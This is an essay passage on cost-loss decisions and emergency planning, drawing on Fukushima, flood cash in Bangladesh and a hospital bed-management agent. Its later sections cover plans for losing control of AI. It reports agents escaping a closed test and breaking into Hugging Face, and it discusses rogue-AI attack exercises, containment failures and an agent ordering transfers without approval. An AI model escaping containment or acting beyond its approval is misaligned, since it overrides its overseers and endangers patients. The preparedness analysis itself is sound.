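Repairing the agent could be a better purchase than the desk, if the group trusts its tests of the repaired version. The last row matters because people at the desk could also free beds while the agent holds its requests. A surge and an outage occur together in 20% of years, and the engineer expects the agent to wait in 95% of those cases, or 19% of all years. He could therefore support the desk while still believing that the agent waits. Protection that helps whatever the agent does depends less on predicting its behavior correctly.

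These figures are averages, and the group's actual losses could differ from them. At 8% a year, there is a 43% chance that ten years pass without an unapproved transfer during an outage. The group would then have spent 2 million dollars on a desk that seemed useless. Stephenson (2025) derived formulas for both the average and the variance of the total loss over many such decisions. A hospital that could not survive a loss of 4 million might reasonably pay for the desk even at a probability below 5%.

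### Two nuclear plants and one tsunami

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami about 13 metres high into two nuclear plants. The three reactors at Onagawa, 80 km from the epicentre, shut down safely, but three of the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, 150 km away, melted down.

The plants' owners had started with almost the same forecast. Tohoku Electric used old records to estimate a tsunami of about 3 metres at Onagawa, and TEPCO used the tsunami that followed a 1960 earthquake in Chile to estimate 3.1 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. But Tohoku Electric also set up a committee of nine experts. *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant* (Sasagawa and Hirata, 2012) reports that the committee warned of higher waves if an earthquake struck further south, as in 869 and 1611. The committee judged that a site about 15 metres above the sea would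 be high enough, and the company chose 14.8. Sasagawa and Hirata worked for Tohoku Electric, so this is the company's own account.

TEPCO built four of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors 10 metres above sea level. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes the company's later tsunami estimates. In 2002, a new method gave an estimate of 5.7 metres, and TEPCO raised some pumps. In 2008, it made trial calculations with different assumptions about where an earthquake could occur. These gave waves of up to 10.2 metres that could run up to 15.7 metres on the site, close to the 15.5 metres the water reached in 2011.

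TEPCO did not act on the trial figures. Its staff later explained that no magnitude 8 earthquake had been recorded off Fukushima, that neither government agencies nor the civil engineers' society expected a large tsunami to start there, and that the source of the 869 tsunami was still uncertain. The company asked for a review of the methods, which would have led to a new method in 2013.

More study was a reasonable response to uncertain calculations, but TEPCO could have taken some precautions while it waited. Research from 2001 had suggested that very large tsunamis might strike that coast every 800 to 1,100 years. If one strikes every 1,000 years on average, the chance of one during five years of study is about 0.5%. By the cost-loss rule, watertight doors that cost 0.1% of the loss from a meltdown would be worth installing for those five years alone if they worked, but a sea wall that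 cost 2% of the loss would not be worth building. The National Research Council lists several cheaper measures, including sealing entrances and moving generators and batteries higher. It cautions that these might not have been enough, though they might have given operators more time.

Synolakis and Kânoğlu take the firmer view in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*. That is easier to say in hindsight, because the 2008 calculation stands out partly for coming so close to what happened. TEPCO had acted on other warnings. After an earthquake in 2007, it built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and installed a fire system that could inject water into the reactors, and both helped in 2011.

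Onagawa's height did not fully protect the plant. The ground sank about a metre during the earthquake, leaving the site less than a metre above the water, and seawater still entered a basement and disabled two emergency generators. The plant also needed its other generators and the only one of its five external power lines that survived. The forecast of a 3-metre tsunami was far too low, but the company had not relied on it alone.

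### Cash before a flood

The World Food Programme (WFP), a United Nations agency, used a forecast much more directly in Bangladesh in July 2020. It agreed in advance who would receive money, what forecast would release it and where the money would come from. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, describe two triggers along the Jamuna River:

- **Readiness:** forecasts gave a more than 50% chance that the river would exceed its one-in-five-year flow for three days running, with ten days' notice. Staff then telephoned households to check their details.
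- **Activation:** the five-day forecast put the water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. The agency then released the cash.

The readiness trigger went off on 4 July and the activation trigger on 11 July. WFP sent 23,434 households enough money for about two weeks of food, and more than half of the households were paid on 14 July. On average, the money arrived about a week before the local flood peak, although some payments went out after it. In 2019, similar help arrived 100 days after the peak.

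To measure the effect, Pople and colleagues surveyed 6,803 households on the payment list and 2,235 that WFP had excluded because they had no working account with the one mobile-payment company it used. About 59% of the households on the list had done something to prepare, compared with 53% of the excluded households. Those on the list were also more likely to have moved their animals to safety (21% against 17%). About three months later, their children were more likely to have eaten three meals the previous day (84% against 80%).

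The largest difference was in hunger during the flood. In a smaller survey five months later, 29% of excluded households recalled that an adult had gone a whole day without eating, compared with about 11% of those on the payment list. By then, the earlier differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, though adults in the paid households were eating better.

The study was not randomised, so the paid households, which were slightly better educated, may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The researchers also could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of the warning that came with it. The main gap for judging forecasts is that no group received the same cash soon after the flood. The study therefore gives good evidence that early cash was better than none for several months, but weaker evidence that paying before the peak was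 better than paying just after. Some benefits, such as moving animals before the water arrives, need early payment.

Unlike most emergency measures, sending money to very poor households does some good even if no flood comes, so a false alarm would have wasted little of it.

### Choosing a trigger for the hospital

Once the desk exists, the group has to decide when the desk's staff should suspend the agent. Suppose each suspension costs $5,000 in overtime and delayed moves, and the approval link fails 50 times a year. Suppose also that a surge of patients coincides with a failure in 20% of years, and that the hospital declares a major incident in time in 90% of these cases. If nobody suspends the agent in such a case, it causes the $4 million loss 40% of the time.

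| When staff suspend the agent | Cost of suspensions per year | Expected loss per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every failure of the link | 250,000 | 0 | 250,000 |
| At a failure during a declared major incident | 900 | 32,000 | 32,900 |
| Never | 0 | 320,000 | 320,000 |

The narrower trigger is much cheaper, even though it sometimes misses. It reduces the expected cost that the desk averts from 320,000 dollars a year to about 287,000, which is still more than the desk's price. The trigger is easier to agree on than the desk because, when a surge and an outage have both occurred, spending 5,000 dollars to avert a loss of 4 million is worthwhile if the chance of a failure is above 0.125%, and even the engineer puts that chance at 5%.

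Frequent false alarms also make people stop responding. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) changed the standard cost-loss problem so that the share of people who comply with a warning depends on how often warnings prove false. If ward staff ignored half of the weekly suspensions and kept using the agent, the first rule would cost 125,000 dollars in suspensions and 160,000 in losses, raising its total to 285,000.

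Better forecasting cannot remove all false alarms. If staff act whenever the forecast chance of trouble is 40%, and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, 60% of their alarms will be false. The group should tell staff this in advance, or they may take ordinary false alarms as proof that the trigger doesn't work.

### Exercises, and what follows them

In July 2004, federal, state and local officials met in Louisiana to plan for a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans. They recognised that many residents had no car to leave in. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, before officials had finished the plans or acted on most of what they had learned. Thousands of people waited days for buses.

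The officials had imagined the right disaster, but they lacked the link between forecast and action that the WFP had in Bangladesh, where the money and the list of recipients were ready. When the hospital's exercise exposes a problem, someone should therefore be given a budget and a deadline for fixing it before the exercise ends.

A successful rehearsal can also give people too much confidence, because staff may find success in an easy rehearsal as reassuring as success in a hard one. Suppose the group thinks its desk is equally likely to be well or badly prepared. If everyone knows the date of the rehearsal, a well-prepared desk might succeed 90% of the time and a badly prepared one 80%. A success would then raise the chance that the desk is well prepared from 50% to only 53%. In an unannounced drill at night, the success rates might be 80% and 20%, and a success would raise that chance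 to 80%.

Rehearsing a single story also encourages plans that fit only that story. If the desk relies on telephones because everyone imagines a computer failure, it will be useless in an outage that also cuts off the telephones. Planning for the loss of a function, whatever the cause, covers more situations. At Fukushima Daini, another plant that the 2011 tsunami flooded, staff replaced damaged pumps and motors and laid nearly 9 km of temporary power cable. They could do this because one external power line had survived and their instruments still worked. The hospital could add an unscripted fault to each drill, such as a missing key or an absent manager, to see what its staff can do without the plan.

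### Plans for losing control of an AI system

An if-then commitment, such as the hospital's trigger, is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition arises. An AI company could promise that if an agent reaches the internet from a closed test, staff will stop every test on the same server until they know how it got out. A rule like that might have stopped OpenAI's agents after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. Because the rule would also stop many harmless tests, the company would be tempted to abandon it. The company should therefore give the person who decides whether to stop tests enough authority to interrupt valuable work.

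Governments and companies were slow to agree on such conditions. In a July 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They define loss of control as the failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. They recommended regular exercises and written rules for escalation, and warned that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

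The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a scale of warning levels that could serve as triggers for emergency measures. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers several incidents with a consistent pattern across different deployments. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. To use the scale this way, a company would have to decide how many incidents make a pattern, who counts them and what happens at each level. It would also have to act before level 4, because measurable harm has begun by then.

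Lawmakers have begun to address the subject. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites California's Senate Bill 53 and a proposed federal law, the AI Risk Evaluation Act. China included AI security incidents in its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), and one of its standards committees issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services that September.

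Most of this work is about preventing or detecting an incident. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that very little work addresses what to do once a system is operating outside human control, and proposes a framework for containing the system and making infrastructure and institutions more resilient. Chatham House, a British policy institute, makes a similar argument about international crises. It thinks improvising the entire response would probably take too long, and recommends preparing tools that states can use without first agreeing on a comprehensive treaty.

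A RAND exercise showed why improvising is hard. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which participants played senior American security officials who had to recommend a response to the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue agent or someone else. Many thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue agent had already spread so widely. They wanted faster analysis of attacks, stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan in advance.

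Four runs of one invented attack can reveal a disagreement, but they can't show how likely such an attack is or whether a detailed plan would work. Still, identifying an attacker is a real problem. OpenAI, for example, was slow to recognise an intrusion by its own agents. A useful plan would therefore begin with steps that make sense whoever is responsible, such as isolating affected computers and preserving their logs, and leave retaliation until later.

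The public record does not show whether any government has used a loss-of-control plan in a real incident. The July 2026 intrusion was an obvious occasion to use one, but public accounts of it mainly describe what the companies did. Until someone uses a plan, the evidence for it comes from exercises and other kinds of disaster.

### Whether agents should respond first

In August 2026, two software engineers disagreed about how far companies should rely on AI agents in a more ordinary kind of emergency, a software outage. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should investigate every alert, fix what they can and wake a person only when they cannot solve the problem. Companies now set their alert thresholds high to spare their engineers, and so miss early signs of trouble. An agent could check thousands of weak signals at little cost. Tane is building a product to do this,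 so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) accepts that agents will fix many problems, but he worries about a complex incident in which the agent tries several repairs and makes matters worse before any person gets involved. Responders must then understand both the original fault and what the agent has done, perhaps while the agent is still making changes.

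Suppose engineers working alone always take 45 minutes to restore a service. With an agent responding first, 95% of failures last 10 minutes and the other 5% last three hours. The average falls to 18.5 minutes, which might suit an online shop. But a hospital that can manage without its bed system for one hour, but not three, would be worse off, because one failure in 20 would now last too long.

Tane's scheme relies on the agent to ask for help when it needs it, which is a risk if agents are as overconfident as the models that Barkan and colleagues tested in 2025. A company can instead set a time limit after which the system automatically calls a person, whatever the agent reports.

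Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an arrangement between the two positions. Claude is the first responder when Anthropic's systems for building and testing software fail, and posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Its most common fix is a proposed code change for an engineer to review. A separate agent can expand or scale back the gradual release of a new feature by itself. Anthropic, which sells Claude, acknowledges that Claude's first explanation is sometimes wrong but doesn't give an error rate. A broken test system mostly delays the company's own engineers, so success there is limited evidence for letting agents act where a mistake could injure someone.

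LeadDev, a publication for software managers, recommends starting with agents that only give advice and widening their role as they prove reliable. This would provide evidence before the agent can do harm, but mostly about common failures. An agent could be right about 500 routine faults without being tested on the kind that worries Hochstein. The hospital could let an agent diagnose any network fault immediately, since reading logs doesn't cause anyone to be moved, while calling a technician at the same time and requiring her approval for changes. Juliette Kayyem, a former American homeland security official, took a similar position at the conference Harvard Kennedy School reported on. She wanted to use predictive tools up to the point of decision, with a person responsible for what happened next.

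### Reviewing the forecast afterwards

After an outage, the hospital can use the Brier score to evaluate its forecast of the agent's behaviour, if the conditions stated in the forecast occurred. It should also review the decisions people based on the forecast, because a good Brier score doesn't guarantee that acting on the forecast saved money.

*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) proposes a score that compares the expected expense of acting on a forecast with that of acting on historical frequencies. The score is positive if the forecast helped and negative if the decision-maker would have done better using the historical frequencies.

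Suppose that over several years the approval link fails 100 times, and in 4 of those cases the wards need the desk to take over. The staff take over 15 times, including 3 of the 4 times it matters. Taking over costs 5,000 dollars, and failing to do so when necessary costs 50,000. Their total expense is

15 × 5,000 + 1 × 50,000 = 125,000 dollars.

If they had used only the historical rate of 4%, they would never have taken over and would have lost 200,000. With perfect foresight, they would have spent 20,000. A common measure of value, which CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, explains, is the share of the possible saving that the forecast achieved:

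(200,000 − 125,000) / (200,000 − 20,000) = 0.42.

If a missed case cost only 20,000 dollars, the same decisions would have cost 95,000 dollars, while never taking over would have cost 80,000, so the forecasts' value would be −0.25. A hospital with this much less to lose from a missed case should have ignored the forecasts, even though they would be just as accurate.

A near miss can show that a forecast was wrong even though nobody was hurt. Suppose the agent orders a transfer without approval, but a porter notices the mistake and leaves the patient in bed. The patient is safe, but the forecast that the agent would wait for approval has failed. If the group had thought failure rates of 5% and 40% equally likely, this failure should raise the probability of the 40% rate from 50% to 89%. If the group instead recorded the night as a success because the patient was safe, it would raise the probability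 of the 5% rate to 61%. The safe Lion Air flight before the crash was a similar near miss.

The opposite problem arises when the desk suspends the agent and nothing happens. The staff may have prevented a disaster, or the agent may have been about to wait for approval anyway. Kayyem measures success in disaster management by the harm avoided, which the group can estimate here. It can replay the night's records to a copy of the agent 50 times without the suspension. If the copy moves patients without approval in 20 of those runs, the suspension averted an expected loss of about 1.6 million dollars, provided the copy behaves as the real agent would have. The group should also replay some outages in which the desk did not act, because replaying only the suspensions would reveal false alarms but miss the times when harm was avoided by luck.
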